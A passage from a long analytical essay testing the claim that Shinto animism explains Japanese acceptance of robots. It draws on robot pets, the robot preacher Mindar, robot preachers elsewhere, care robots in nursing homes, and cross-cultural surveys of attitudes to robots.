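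A soul that a company can back up has little in common with a spirit that an object acquires through long use. Such a soul also depends on the company staying in business. One aibo owner told Kamino and colleagues that she had chosen a robot because she feared losing a living dog, but now feared the end of product support. Another was uneasy about copying memories into a new body and wondered whether it was right to duplicate a life.

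Kamino and colleagues interviewed thirteen owners of aibo, Lovot and RoBoHoN, Sharp's small talking humanoid. Ten were women, and their ages ranged from 31 to 76. Most of the aibo owners were over 60, while two of the four Lovot owners were in their early thirties and two in their early fifties. The researchers had met them through earlier fieldwork, so the sample represents committed owners rather than the market as a whole. Many of the owners worried less about the robot's death than about their own, and three friends had promised to look after one another's robot dogs.

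In Tech Briefs' *People, not design features, make a robot social*, Waki Kamino, who led the research, disputes that such people are lonely. She found that owners meet for coffee, hold birthday parties for their robots and have many friends, some of whom they met through the robots. A Lovot fan in a 2019 fieldwork report by CASTAC, an anthropology group, thought affection from a robot was much like affection from a pet or a person, and stressed that it was the owner's choice.

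The simplest of the new robot pets hardly imitate animals. *Haptic Creatures*, a study of robots that people mainly stroke and hold, points out that these robots lack the emotion-reading software of robots such as Pepper. Moflin, a small furry robot from the electronics company Casio, is part of the same trend. Casio launched it in Japan in 2024 and began selling it in the United States and Britain in 2025, so it evidently expected Moflin to appeal to people without a Shinto upbringing.

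## Mindar and other robot preachers

At the Aibo funerals, a priest led the service and small robots helped with the chanting. At Kōdai-ji, a Zen temple in Kyoto founded in 1606, a robot called Mindar gives a whole sermon. The temple presents it as Kannon, the bodhisattva of compassion. A bodhisattva gives up seeking nirvana to save others. If any machine in Japan is accepted because of religion, it should be Mindar, so it is a good test of the animism thesis.

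### A bodhisattva beside the car park

The temple developed Mindar with Ishiguro, the roboticist who later led the design of the *haniwa* pavilion, through a committee formed in 2017. *The Android and the Fax* (Baffelli, 2021) puts the cost of the project at roughly 50 million yen (over 400,000 euros), about half of it for the robot. The temple showed Mindar to monks and journalists in February 2019, and the public sermons began in March.

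Mindar is 195 centimetres tall, with a silicone face and hands and a body of exposed motors and wires. It can turn its head and upper body and move its hands, but it cannot walk. It stands in a hall next to the car park, away from the temple's main buildings. When Baffelli visited in January 2020, people had to book by fax to hear it. About ten came, while many tourists queued for the temple itself.

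Mindar's performance lasts about 25 minutes. The room goes dark and pictures appear on the walls, including an audience of temple staff filmed in advance. They ask Mindar questions, and it turns towards them to answer. It explains the Heart Sutra, a short scripture about emptiness, and ends by chanting it. Priests write and enter all its words, so it can't answer visitors' questions.

In the script, Mindar first says that an android has no attachments and so is closer to Buddhahood than a person is. Later it says that "A robot is not a sentient being that suffers distress", and that only humans have a sympathetic heart. This makes it hard to cite Mindar as proof that the Japanese see a mind in machines, because the temple tells its visitors that machines don't have one.

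The head priest, Tenshō Gotō, had long wished to hear the historical Buddha teach in person. He hopes eventually to recreate the Buddha and other great figures, even Jesus, as androids that people can question. He also says that a robot cannot die and that his successors can keep adding to what it teaches. Buddhistdoor's *Kyoto Temple Unveils Android Version of Kannon Bodhisattva* reports the more immediate aim of explaining Buddhism in plain speech and attracting younger people.

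### The designer's reason and the priest's

Kureha quotes Mindar's designer, Kohei Ogawa, who told the BBC in 2020 that Japanese people can see a deity in any object. This is about the broadest form of the animist half of the thesis, but it doesn't fit very well with how Mindar's appearance was decided. Gotō wanted the robot to look as little like a human as possible, but he gave way when Ishiguro's team recommended a human face and hands to help viewers connect with it. If visitors could see a deity in any object, a plain metal box would have been enough. Ogawa could fairly answer that people may see a deity in a box without being moved by it, and that the face was meant to move them.

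Ogawa has also given a reason for Mindar that doesn't involve spirits. According to Futurism, he told The Diplomat that "the monks are like robots" and complained that they read the Heart Sutra to worshippers like poetry and never discuss what it means.

The temple's reasoning draws instead on the Lotus Sutra, in which Kannon takes whatever form will help the person in need. Japanese Buddhists traditionally count thirty-three of these forms. A temple pamphlet that Schodt quotes in *The Metaphysical Can Opener* presents the android as the latest of them, for the many people who are still suffering. In another document, the temple states that "Kannon has transformed into a robot" and denies that anyone made an image of Kannon out of one.

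On this account, Mindar is holy because one particular bodhisattva took its form. This reasoning does not extend to the cash register at the temple shop, though on Ogawa's account someone could see a deity in that too. Gotō also believes, like Masahiro Mori, that both humans and machines have Buddha-nature, but Baffelli points out that he does not speak of robots as spirits. Neither of his ideas is unique to Japan, since Buddhists in China and elsewhere also worship Kannon.

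Gotō told Baffelli that foreign visitors were more critical of Mindar than Japanese visitors, and that they compared it to Frankenstein's monster. Although he is a priest who believes the robot is a bodhisattva, he attributed its friendlier reception among the Japanese to their having grown up with the cartoons Astro Boy and Doraemon.

### What visitors wrote

Baffelli read comments that visitors wrote between March and May 2019, and most were very positive. People found Mindar kind, felt calmer afterwards, or understood emptiness for the first time. One wrote that it seemed alive when it moved. Another was surprised to have felt touched because they hadn't thought that a robot could "have a soul". This visitor evidently did not hold an animist view of robots before seeing Mindar, though the experience may have changed that.

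Others disliked the voice, missed being able to ask questions, or could not see the android as Kannon. The temple's staff also told Baffelli that some people cried or tried to touch the robot, while others thought it should not be preaching in a temple.

Good Morning America's *Robot 'deity' preaches Buddha's scripture in Japanese temple* features Miyuki Tanaka, a 62-year-old regular worshipper who looks after her elderly mother and suffers from mood swings. It describes her joining a "pious crowd" every week, whereas Baffelli found about ten people. Both the regulars and the people who wrote comments had chosen to hear a robot preach, so their warmth towards it is weak evidence of how Japanese people in general feel.

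### Sermons, credibility and donations

*Exposure to Robot Preachers Undermines Religious Commitment* (2023), by Jackson, Yam and colleagues, reports a more systematic test. It starts from the theory that people find religious leaders credible when they make sacrifices, such as fasting or remaining celibate, that would make no sense without real belief. A robot gives nothing up, and people doubt that it can believe anything, so it should be less convincing even with a perfect sermon. The researchers tested this prediction in three places.

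| | Kōdai-ji, Kyoto | Taoist temple, Singapore | Online, United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 398 visitors | 239 visitors | 274 Christians |
| What they compared | Mindar and a human preacher, with different sermons | A robot and a human preacher, with the same sermon | The same written sermon, presented as the work of an AI or a person |
| How much less credible the machine was | 0.39 points on a 5-point scale | 1.15 points on a 5-point scale | 3.15 points on a 10-point scale |
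| Religious commitment | 68% gave money after Mindar, 80% after the human | Smaller donations after the robot, and fewer people willing to hand out flyers | 5.41 out of 10 for the AI sermon, 6.41 for the human one |

Research assistants stood outside the two neighbouring buildings at Kōdai-ji where Mindar and the human preacher gave their sermons, for six weeks during the pandemic, when Japan was closed to foreign tourists. Visitors rated both preachers on statements such as whether the priest believes the sermon's message. The visitors then received 1,000 yen for their time and could give any part of it to the temple. The researchers left out 24 people who had come specially to see Mindar, though including them hardly changed the results. Mindar's audience was less likely than the human preacher's to give anything, but about as likely to give the whole 1,000 yen.

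The main weakness of the Kyoto study is that the researchers did not assign visitors to the robot or the human preacher. Of those who saw Mindar, 39 percent believed in God, compared with 62 percent of those who saw the human. The difference in donations remained after the researchers adjusted for religious beliefs and earlier donations, but the two audiences may have differed in other ways. Mindar's sermon also came with special effects, which some visitors had found distracting.

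The Singapore experiment avoids most of these problems. The researchers chose at random which days had a robot preacher, and both preachers delivered the same two chapters of the *Tao Te Ching*, the central Taoist scripture. Donations were about a quarter lower on the robot's days. The experiment lasted only two weeks, so a few unusual days could have affected the result. Still, the result makes it considerably more likely that the robot itself caused the drop in Kyoto too.

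These results weaken the thesis but don't refute it. The Kyoto visitors heard the robot in a Buddhist temple that presents it as a bodhisattva, yet they found it less credible than an ordinary priest. The drop in donations came mainly from people who thought highly of human preachers, while those who thought less of them gave about as readily after either sermon. People who respect priests are presumably among the more religious visitors, so if Japanese religion made people welcome robots, they should have been the most receptive.

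However, a visitor could enjoy Mindar, and even think it had a spirit, but still find a human preacher more credible on suffering because the human has suffered. Some of the Kyoto figures are also consistent with the thesis. The credibility gap there was only about a third as large as in Singapore, and Mindar's average score of 3.12 was slightly above the middle of the scale. These results might reflect a Japanese openness to robots, but they might equally reflect differences between the two temples' robots and congregations, or the fact that people in Kyoto rated both preachers while people in Singapore rated only the one they had heard.

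The supplement to *Exposure to Robot Preachers Undermines Religious Commitment* comes closer to testing animism itself. In Singapore the researchers also asked whether robots in general can think, plan, feel pain or be happy. People who saw more mind in robots rated the robot preacher 0.84 points less credible than the human, compared with 1.48 points for people who saw less. So an animist attitude may well make a robot preacher more acceptable, though not as acceptable as a person. Seeing more mind in robots did not reliably protect the temple's credibility, which still fell when it used a robot. The researchers didn't ask the Kyoto visitors these questions, so nobody knows whether the same holds there.

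### The chanting machine in Yokohama

Mindar had a much simpler predecessor. In 1993 a funeral chapel in Yokohama began using a robot priest to chant prayers for the dead, and scholars have since cited it as an example of Shinto animism. Gygi traces the example to a 1993 article in the magazine *Colors* titled "Buddhist Monk Machine". Geraci used the article in his 2006 paper, and Jensen and Blok took the example from Geraci for a 2013 article on techno-animism. Gygi writes that Jensen and Blok had to recast the Buddhist machine as a Shinto priest to make it fit their argument.

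However, Baffelli, drawing on work by Rambelli, reports that the machine could deliver prayers for seven Buddhist sects, Shinto and two Christian denominations. This complicates Gygi's correction but doesn't support the Shinto reading, since Shinto was only one of ten settings. Its inclusion doesn't show that Shinto teaches that machines have souls, any more than the Christian settings show that Christianity does.

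The Australian journalist Ben Hills interviewed the machine's designer, Hideo Yoshino, and the chapel's curator, Tōru Sakurai, who explained it in practical terms. They denied wanting to put live priests out of business, but pointed out that the robot never forgot an anniversary, and that "it never makes a mistake and you get the service free." Gygi doesn't claim that saving money mattered more than religion, and he notes that Buddhism has long been comfortable with business. But reliability and free service would appeal just as much to a customer who thought the machine was completely lifeless.

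Buddhist temples have used mechanical devices for prayers and invocations for centuries, and this practice explains the Yokohama machine better than animism does. Hōtoku-ji, a temple in Hyōgo Prefecture, has a robot monk that starts chanting when its sensor detects a visitor. Rambelli argues that such machines shift attention from the person who performs a rite to the rite itself. If the chanting is what matters, the chanter doesn't need a spirit or beliefs. This would also explain why a machine might do well at chanting and badly at preaching, where listeners want to know whether the speaker means it.

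### From Pepper to Buddharoid

In 2017 Pepper, a humanoid robot that the technology company SoftBank had introduced in 2014, wore Buddhist robes at a funeral ceremony, where it read scriptures, chanted and tapped a drum. SoftBank sold Pepper mainly as a companion and receptionist, and some nursing homes tried it too. The funeral act received wide press coverage, but demand for the robot was weak and SoftBank stopped making it in 2020. The coverage is therefore a poor guide to whether Japanese customers wanted a robot priest.

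Japan's most active developer of religious machines is now Seiji Kumagai's group at Kyoto University, which builds Buddhist chatbots. Kyoto University's *Development of Buddhist AI Humanoid Robot 'Buddharoid'* (2026) describes the latest one, BuddhaBot-Plus, which first answers a question with phrases from Buddhist scriptures, then uses an OpenAI language model to interpret and explain them. In February 2026 the group and two companies presented Buddharoid, which combines this chatbot with a Unitree G1, a Chinese-made humanoid robot. Unlike Mindar, Buddharoid can walk and hold a conversation. The developers trained it to move at a solemn pace and to press its palms together in prayer.

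Buddharoid has a Chinese body and an American language model, and is Japanese mainly in its religious training. The university's announcement does not mention kami or spirits in things, though a robot monk would be an obvious reason to mention them. It presents the robot as "Traditional Knowledge Tech" and suggests that similar robots, trained on management philosophy, could work as business consultants.

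The developers' other reasons are practical. According to The Express Tribune's *AI robot monk unveiled in Japan* (2026), they think Buddharoid can answer sensitive questions that people hesitate to share with other humans, and may one day ease a shortage of monks. The first reason fits poorly with animism, because people may find it easier to confide in a machine when they feel that nobody is there to judge them. That June, Jiji Press still described the robot taking over rituals as a future possibility in Adnkronos' *FOCUS* (2026).

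Ryall (2026) reports in *Japan’s empty temples seek new ways to survive* that Japan has around 77,000 temples and that as many as 17,000 have no full-time resident priest. Congregations have shrunk, especially in the countryside, and some temples are up for sale. *Tempel in Japan kämpften mit KI-Mönchen gegen sinkende Mitgliederzahlen* (Ziegler, 2026) also links interest in AI monks to falling membership. A temple that cannot find or afford a priest has reason to consider a robot, whatever it believes about machines. But such a temple could hardly afford a Mindar, and Kōdai-ji, one of Kyoto's major tourist attractions, is not such a temple.

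### Robot clergy elsewhere

Christians have built robot preachers too, and Kyoto University's announcement mentions two, a robot nun called ClémenCE and a robot angel called CelesTE. In 2017 the Protestant Church in Germany marked 500 years since the Reformation with BlessU-2, a robot in Wittenberg that read out blessings in five languages. SanTO, a small robot in the form of a Catholic saint, went to South American Catholics in 2019 and was meant to listen to confessions and offer encouragement from the Bible. Its designer, Gabriele Trovato, worked at Waseda University in Tokyo, so it is partly a product of Japanese robotics, but its users were not Japanese. Kumagai himself has made a catechism chatbot, according to The Standard's *AI robot monk unveiled in Japan*.

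Other Buddhist countries have gone at least as far as Japan. Longquan Monastery in Beijing has a robot monk called Xian'er. South Korea's largest Buddhist order, the Jogye Order, has ordained a humanoid robot as a monk (Diario Panorama, *Un robot se convierte en monje budista en Corea del Sur*, 2026). A purely Shinto explanation cannot account for any of these robots. Okuno's Buddhist version fits the Chinese and Korean robots but not the German one.

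These examples show who built robot clergy, but they are much weaker evidence of how warmly worshippers received them. BlessU-2 was part of an anniversary exhibition, and a church can tolerate a robot for a summer without wanting one in the pulpit. Mindar also has a higher rank than the Christian robots. BlessU-2 only reads blessings and SanTO only looks like a saint, while Kōdai-ji presents Mindar as Kannon in person. That claim is fairly easy to make in a religion where a bodhisattva can take any form, and would be much harder to make in a church that teaches a single incarnation. But the scripture behind the idea reached Japan from the Asian mainland, and Chinese and Korean Buddhists could use it in the same way.

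## Care robots in nursing homes

Nursing homes are a harder test of the animism thesis than temples because using a robot there takes more work. A visitor to Mindar only has to listen to a sermon, but a care worker has to fetch a robot, clean it and fit it into a shift that may already be short-staffed. If the thesis is right, Japanese people should still welcome robots that cause some inconvenience.

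### The case for care robots

People aged 65 and over made up 29.3 percent of Japan's population in 2024 (Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues, *Robots and labor in the service sector*, 2026). Japan had about 2.15 million care workers in 2022, and according to health ministry slides from June 2026, it will need 2.72 million in 2040, or 570,000 more. The jobs are hard to fill because the work strains the back and pays badly. In 2017 care workers earned an average of 965 yen an hour, when the average minimum wage was 902 yen.

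The government long treated robots as the alternative to large-scale immigration. In 2017 only 213 foreigners passed the examination for certified care workers, compared with 65,000 Japanese, as Marshall (2023) notes in *Review of Wright, James. Robots Won't Save Japan*. In Marshall's view, policy created a false choice between robots and foreigners. He points to married women, most of whom say they would like to work more but hold back because of a tax threshold. Homes have since hired foreign workers rather than wait for robots. In the Welfare and Medical Service Agency's 2026 report on staffing in special nursing homes, 65.1 percent of homes employed foreign workers, and 64.0 percent were still short of staff.

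By 2018, Marshall reports, Japan's national government had put more than $300 million into care robots, while the world market for them was worth $48 million and Japan's share was $19 million. Prefectures began subsidising purchases in 2015, typically paying half the price, up to 100,000 yen per robot. The limit for lifting and bathing equipment is now 1 million yen. A supplementary budget for fiscal 2025 added 22 billion yen for care technology and for helping providers cooperate and improve their management. The ministry wants care work to take 20 percent less labour by 2040.

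The cabinet's 2015 robot strategy also aimed to raise from 60 to 80 percent the share of people who wanted to use robots when giving care. Support was already fairly high, but officials evidently thought that many people still needed persuading.

### Seven months at Sakura

The anthropologist James Wright studied the use of care robots in a Japanese nursing home for his book *Robots Won't Save Japan* (2023), which takes its title from two earlier Japanese books called *Robots Will Save Japan*. He first spent three months with engineers at the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology, who were running the world's largest care-robot project. He then spent seven months at a publicly funded nursing home in Kanagawa Prefecture, which he calls Sakura. There he observed the staff at work before, during and after six-week trials of three robots.

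The staff rejected Hug, a machine for lifting people, perhaps more firmly than either of the other robots, although it should have been the easiest to like. In *Relatives and Robots*, a conversation published by AAGE, an association for the anthropology of ageing, Wright explains that more than 80 percent of the care workers reported back pain. Residents who needed lifting had to be lifted eight times a day. But the staff wanted to care for people with their own hands, and one worker said the machine moved residents around "like a piece of luggage".

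Hug was also awkward to use. A worker had to move the robot to the resident before it could move the resident, and it was too big for some rooms and corridors, so it caused traffic jams. It did not allow for different body shapes. According to Hundt (2024), in *Can 'Robots Won't Save Japan' Save Robotics?*, lifting by hand had given staff and residents a chance to joke and gossip, and Hug took much of that away.

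The remark about luggage fits poorly with the animism thesis. The comparison is insulting only if luggage is a mere object, and the worker feared that the machine would turn a person into one. Someone who thought of Hug as a fellow worker with a spirit would have had less reason to make that comparison.

Paro, the therapy seal, responds to sound and touch much like a small pet. Some residents welcomed it. One woman with dementia, whom Wright calls Ito, was fond of animals and became strongly attached to it. She wanted to eat with Paro, took it to her room to be alone with it and spoke to people less often. Some staff thought Paro stimulated her, while others worried that it was making her dementia worse by encouraging her to withdraw into her own world.

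Pepper, SoftBank's humanoid robot, could talk and gesture, and its role was to help with recreation. If it led the exercises, a care worker might be free for other work. But Marshall reads the book as saying that the robots were of little value to residents unless a staff member joined in at the same time. On that account, Pepper could not save much labour, however much residents enjoyed it.

All three robots created extra work, because someone had to clean, store, maintain and update them, and move them around the building. Wright argues that this work displaced the skilled part of the job, talking to residents and getting to know them. The engineers had thought of care as a series of separate physical and verbal tasks, a view he calls "algorithmic care", and had left out the tasks that a robot adds.

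The director, Mr. K., decided at the end of the trials that none of the robots had saved enough of the staff's time. The robots were also expensive. The anthropologist Anne Allison, who popularized the term techno-animism, reviewed *Robots Won't Save Japan* for Pacific Affairs. She was more struck that some residents were content with the robots or actively welcomed them, while the staff objected because the machines interfered with the personal touch. The staff objected even though the home's workers averaged 400 lifts a day.

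Sakura's staff did not dislike technology in general. They already kept records on iPads, and the home later bought robot vacuum cleaners, which did a job nobody wanted.

Sakura was only one home, and six weeks is a short trial. Staff who are still learning to use a machine will find it slow, so the trials may have exaggerated the extra work. The width of the corridors would still have been a problem once staff had more practice.

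### Was Paro a failure?

Andrew Hundt, a robotics researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, admires Wright's book but thinks its evidence may show that Paro did better than Wright and the staff concluded. He mainly objects that the story describes Ito's behaviour from the outside, with too little about what she wanted.

Hundt reads the same facts differently. People with dementia can find ordinary light and background noise overwhelming, so Ito may have gone to her room because the common area was too much for her. Paro may have soothed her and given her a socially acceptable reason to leave. Hundt adds that many residents of such homes are autistic but undiagnosed, and that an intense interest can bring an autistic person relief. If something like this was true of Ito, taking Paro away to make her socialise would have deprived her of what helped.

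Hundt adds that his account of autism may not fit any particular resident. He also has no better access to Ito's thoughts than the staff had, so his reading is only a possibility. It still exposes a weakness in the trial. The staff and the director judged Paro by whether it helped them run the home, and the person who liked it most did not get to decide. Hundt does not conclude that homes should buy Paro, and he lists cost, extra work, stigma and the risk of infection as obstacles.

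Ito is the best example of a friendly attitude toward a robot at Sakura, but her fondness for animals explains that attitude at least as well as Shinto does. Hundt also cites research in a Canadian hospital where people with dementia responded to Paro with joy and friendship, so Ito's attachment was not uniquely Japanese.

### In the laboratories

Giulia De Togni, a social scientist at the University of Edinburgh, studied the engineers who make care robots. For *Staging the Robot* (De Togni, 2024), she did 14 months of fieldwork at laboratories in Japan and Britain in 2022 and 2023. She interviewed 60 robotics engineers, 30 in each country, and 20 people who might use the robots.

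Engineers at one Japanese university were developing a bulky humanoid to cook and fold clothes. Their slogan was that everyone would have a smart robot that stayed with them for life. When they let De Togni control its arm through sensors worn on her own arm, they told her to move very slowly and stay at least two metres away, then watched through a window from the next room. She made the robot wave at them, and they burst out laughing. One of them explained that the robot was strong enough to be dangerous but also broke easily.

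Many of the engineers told her they did not expect to see intelligent care robots in their lifetimes. Senior roboticists still promised such robots in public, partly to keep receiving grants. She also asked whether the laboratories held workshops where future users could help with the design. Several Japanese researchers did not know what she meant, and one laughed and told her she would find none in Japan. Such workshops were rare in Britain too, though funders there had begun to encourage them.

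De Togni accepts that the Japanese seem more at ease with friendly robots than the British are. She attributes this largely to roboticists who spent decades fitting their designs to public taste, an explanation close to Šabanović's. But an appealing design is of little help if no one has asked care workers what the robot should do.

In a 2026 article in Asia Times, De Togni reports mixed feelings about care robots among the people they would affect. A technology developer told her that among families and caregivers "hope and hesitation sit side by side". Some family carers and professionals welcomed help with lifting, while others feared that care would become impersonal. One care worker said that some older people found the technology useful and others found it confusing and frustrating. All the participants in her research, including the developers, agreed that robots should never fully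 replace human carers.

### What homes have bought

Sakura's decision was typical of its time. A 2019 study of more than 9,000 care facilities found that only about 10 percent had introduced any care robot, and Marshall adds that fewer than half of the staff at the facilities with robots found them useful. Gabriele Vogt and Anne-Sophie König, who visited facilities that year, report in *Robotic devices and ICT in long-term care in Japan* that managers were introducing robots "only reluctantly".

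Use has since grown considerably, but very unevenly. The table gives results from the health ministry's latest survey, which ran from September to November 2025. The first column covers homes and other services where people live or stay overnight. The other two cover every kind of care service that had introduced the device.

| Type of device | Have introduced it | Introduced it but no longer use it | Average price per device |
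|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | 47.2% | 1.8% | 254,000 yen |
| Bathing | 26.2% | 2.7% | 3,318,000 yen |
| Lifting and transfer | 15.8% | 18.7% | 570,000 yen |
| Mobility | 4.4% | 11.8% | 518,000 yen |
| Communication | 2.9% | 18.8% | 394,000 yen |
| Toileting | 2.2% | 12.8% | 418,000 yen |

Only 35 percent of the facilities replied, and those interested in technology may have been more likely to do so. Even so, the differences between devices are large. Monitoring devices, mostly sensors that alert staff when someone gets out of bed or falls, are now in nearly half of homes. Communication devices, the category closest to Paro and Pepper, are in about 3 percent, and nearly a fifth of the facilities that tried them have stopped using them.

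In Eggleston and colleagues' data on nursing homes in 2017, 14.9 percent had monitoring robots, 7.7 percent had lifting robots and 2.8 percent had communication robots. The two surveys cover slightly different kinds of facility, but the share with monitoring robots seems to have roughly tripled and the share with lifting robots doubled, while communication robots hardly spread. If nursing homes adopted robots out of a habit of seeing spirits in machines, one would expect communication robots, which have faces and voices, to have spread the most.

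The ministry's figures are more favorable to lifting machines than Wright's account is. Of the facilities that had introduced one, 83.9 percent said it had reduced the strain on staff. That figure may overstate the benefit, because these facilities had chosen to buy the machines and managers probably filled in many of the forms. But it suggests that a machine like Hug can be worth the effort of using it in a building with enough room.

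### Robots and staff retention

Economists have also found benefits that a reader of Wright might not expect. Eggleston and colleagues studied 857 nursing homes that answered a national survey in 2017, of which 26 percent had some kind of robot. In a simple comparison, managers said that keeping staff was a problem in 30.7 percent of the homes with robots and 32.7 percent of those without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

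Simply comparing homes with and without robots could be misleading, because homes that are losing staff may be the most eager to buy robots. The researchers used the subsidies as a kind of natural experiment. Some prefectures planned to subsidise many robots in 2017 and others few or none, apparently for administrative reasons unrelated to how badly they needed care workers. One more planned robot per nursing home raised the chance that a home had a robot by about 42 percentage points. If the subsidy plans affected staffing only through the robots, any difference in staffing that tracks the plans must be due to the robots.

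Under this method, robots made managers less likely to report trouble keeping staff. Stanford's Shorenstein APARC's *Robots Ease Elder Care Shortages Without Displacing Workers or Diminishing Care Quality* reports that robots also increased the number of care workers by 28 percent and of nurses by 39 percent. All the growth was among non-regular staff, who are often part-time. An earlier summary of the research, the World Economic Forum's *What we can learn from Japan's adoption of robots*, adds that robots modestly reduced nurses' monthly wages, perhaps because there were fewer night rounds or more part-time jobs.

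The direction of these results is more believable than their size. A subsidy of at most 100,000 yen per robot seems small for a staffing increase of a quarter, and prefectures that are good at organising robot subsidies may also be good at helping nursing homes in other ways. The researchers controlled for other subsidies and found that the two groups of prefectures had similar labour markets, which makes that explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

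A second study, *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes* (Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston, 2025), used surveys from 2020 and 2022 to follow homes over time. It found that employment and retention rose in homes that adopted robots, most clearly among non-regular care workers and in homes that adopted monitoring robots. Care workers in homes with robots shifted their effort to "human touch" tasks, and the homes used fewer restraints and had fewer residents with pressure ulcers. These are associations, and improving management might lead a home both to buy robots and to treat its residents better.

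Wright and the economists can both be right because they mostly studied different machines. None of the three robots at Sakura was a monitoring device. A sensor stays where someone installs it, and the night staff can use it to see which rooms they don't need to visit. The ministry's trials in 38 facilities found that sensors saved each night worker an average of 17 minutes of rounds and direct care. Sakura's staff wanted more time with residents. A sensor can free up some time for that, whereas Hug and Pepper took over part of the time staff already spent with residents.

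The economists' results therefore give the animism thesis little support. They show that some robots were useful to Japanese nursing homes, and people can appreciate the quieter nights a bed sensor brings without believing it has a spirit.

### Attitudes, machines or the organisation of work

Staffing and cost explain much of why some homes adopted robots and others didn't. Prefectures share similar religious traditions, yet a prefecture's subsidy plan strongly predicted whether its homes had robots. In the ministry's survey, 67.9 percent of the facilities without any care technology gave the purchase price as a reason, and only 8.0 percent said they were reluctant to use it. Managers may underreport reluctance, but the gap is very wide. If cost and staffing decide whether a home adopts robots, attitudes to robots, animist or otherwise, have little influence. The same was largely true of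 factories in the 1980s, where job security did more than blessings to make robots acceptable.

The thesis is meant to explain why the Japanese accept robots more readily than other people do. If they accept only robots that work well, they are behaving like everyone else. An advocate could still blame the robots' poor reception at Sakura on bad engineering, since care workers can't fairly be expected to welcome a lift that does not fit through the door, and argue that better robots will get the reception the thesis predicts. Wright's fieldwork ended in 2020, before the recent advances in AI, and an article in the Taipei Times (2026) describes caregivers at one nursing home as hopeful about AI companion toys. But to support this part of the thesis, researchers would need to run the same trial in several countries and show that Japanese staff put up with a clumsy robot for longer than staff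 elsewhere.

The explanation most damaging to the thesis is that the staff's attitudes led them to reject the robots. Hug's price does not explain the complaint about luggage, and the worker who made that complaint might have objected to a smoother machine too. However, the staff's objection was mainly about care, not robots in general, since they accepted robot vacuum cleaners. A person could also believe that Hug had a spirit and still think that it should not lift residents. The Sakura case is therefore evidence against the claim that Japanese people accept robots, but only for one kind of robot, and it is very little evidence about whether the staff were animists.

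The staff's attitude may not be especially Japanese either. Jason Danely, who talks with Wright in *Relatives and Robots*, interviewed people caring for elderly relatives in Japan and England. The Japanese carers spoke constantly about touch and closeness, and robots never came up. The English carers' stories seemed the same at first, though he later found differences in how they understood care.

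## Studies comparing attitudes to robots in Japan and elsewhere

If the animism thesis is right that religion makes the Japanese welcome robots, they should like robots more than Europeans and Americans do. Fieldwork in Japanese temples and nursing homes cannot show whether they do, but since the mid-2000s psychologists and roboticists have asked people in Japan and elsewhere the same questions. Almost all of these researchers measured whether people like, trust or fear robots, and they seldom asked whether people see a spirit in robots.

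### A questionnaire about disliking robots

Many of these researchers used the Negative Attitudes toward Robots Scale (NARS), which Tatsuya Nomura and other Japanese researchers published in 2004. Nomura's group turned people's comments about robots into statements and tested them on large Japanese samples.

*Differences on Social Acceptance of Humanoid Robots between Japan and the UK* (Nomura, Syrdal and Dautenhahn, 2015) divides 14 statements about robots into three groups. Respondents rate each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Six are about dealing with robots, such as "I would feel paranoid talking with a robot." Five are about robots' influence on society, such as "Something bad might happen if robots developed into living beings." Three are about emotion, such as "I feel comforted being with robots that have emotions." Agreeing with that last statement shows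 a positive attitude, so researchers reverse its score before adding up the total. Totals range from 14 to 70, and a higher total means a more negative attitude. Someone who answers 3 throughout scores 42.

A low score therefore means that a person has few objections to robots, but not necessarily that they want one at home. The scale also doesn't measure whether people believe robots have spirits. The statement about robots developing into living beings implies that they are not already alive, which a convinced animist might dispute.

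### A test of quick associations

People may not know how they feel about robots, and a Japanese respondent may want to live up to the country's reputation. The Implicit Association Test (IAT) tries to get round both problems by measuring speed. It assumes that people sort things faster when two things that go together in their minds share a key. MacDorman and colleagues used a version with five blocks of trials, which could run like this:

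1. Silhouettes of humanoid robots and people appear one at a time. The participant presses the left key for a robot and the right key for a human.
2. Words appear instead. The left key is for unpleasant words and the right key for pleasant ones.
3. Silhouettes and words appear in mixed order. The left key now means "robot or unpleasant" and the right key "human or pleasant".
4. Only silhouettes appear, but the keys have changed places, so the right key means "robot".
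5. Silhouettes and words appear together again. The right key now means "robot or pleasant" and the left key "human or unpleasant".

The researchers compare a person's speed in the third and fifth blocks. They divide the average difference by the standard deviation of that person's response times to get a score called D. If somebody takes 120 milliseconds longer when robots share a key with pleasant words, and the standard deviation is 300 milliseconds, D is 0.40 in favour of humans. *A Cross-Cultural Comparison on Implicit and Explicit Attitudes Towards Artificial Agents* (Diana, Kawahara and colleagues, 2022) uses the convention that a D of about 0.15 is a slight preference, 0.35 moderate and 0.65 strong. MacDorman and colleagues ran a second test with pictures of weapons and harmless objects in place of the words.

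A fast response on the test may not reflect a sincere belief. In research on alcohol that MacDorman and colleagues cite, heavy drinkers had negative associations with alcohol, perhaps because they knew that other people disapproved of it. An American who has seen many films about killer robots could likewise associate robots with weapons without being afraid of robots. The test also compares robots with people, so a low opinion of people can look like fondness for robots.

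### Students and Aibo fans

Christoph Bartneck, a researcher at Eindhoven University of Technology, led two of the earliest comparisons. In one, *A cross-cultural study on attitudes towards robots* (2005), he, Nomura and colleagues gave the Negative Attitude towards Robots Scale (NARS) to 53 Japanese, 24 Dutch and 19 Chinese people, most of them university students. The Japanese participants were more worried than the others about robots' influence on society, although the researchers had expected them to be particularly positive. The groups did not differ significantly in their attitudes to interacting with robots or to emotions in those interactions. The Chinese participants lived in the Netherlands, so the study is weak evidence about attitudes in China.

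Two years later, *The influence of people's culture and prior experiences with Aibo* (Bartneck, Suzuki and colleagues, 2007) reported on a larger study, of 467 people from seven countries. Critics of the animism thesis often cite this study, which concluded that the Japanese "were not as positive as stereotypically assumed" and were concerned about robots' impact on society and particularly about the emotional side of dealing with them.

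The figures support this only in part. On interaction the Japanese averaged 1.75, which was significantly less negative than the Chinese (2.17), the Germans (2.10) and the Mexicans (3.64). The Americans were the least negative, at 1.49, but not significantly different from the Japanese. On social influence the Japanese average of 2.63 was the third lowest of the seven and significantly below the German one, so it is hard to see why the paper singles out the Japanese as worried. On emotion the Japanese had the highest average, 2.84, but the only significant difference was with the Germans, and it was borderline. The emotion part of the scale has just three statements and is the least reliable.

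The averages depend heavily on who took part. The researchers recruited about half of the participants at universities and the rest through online forums for Aibo, Sony's robot dog. Forum members were clearly friendlier to robots, and they made up 81 of the 135 Japanese but only 41 of the 109 Germans. The paper gives separate scores for the two groups, but its online version mislabels them. The scores below are for the university recruits, with the labels rearranged so that the two groups' scores together reproduce the national averages. Higher numbers again mean a more negative attitude.

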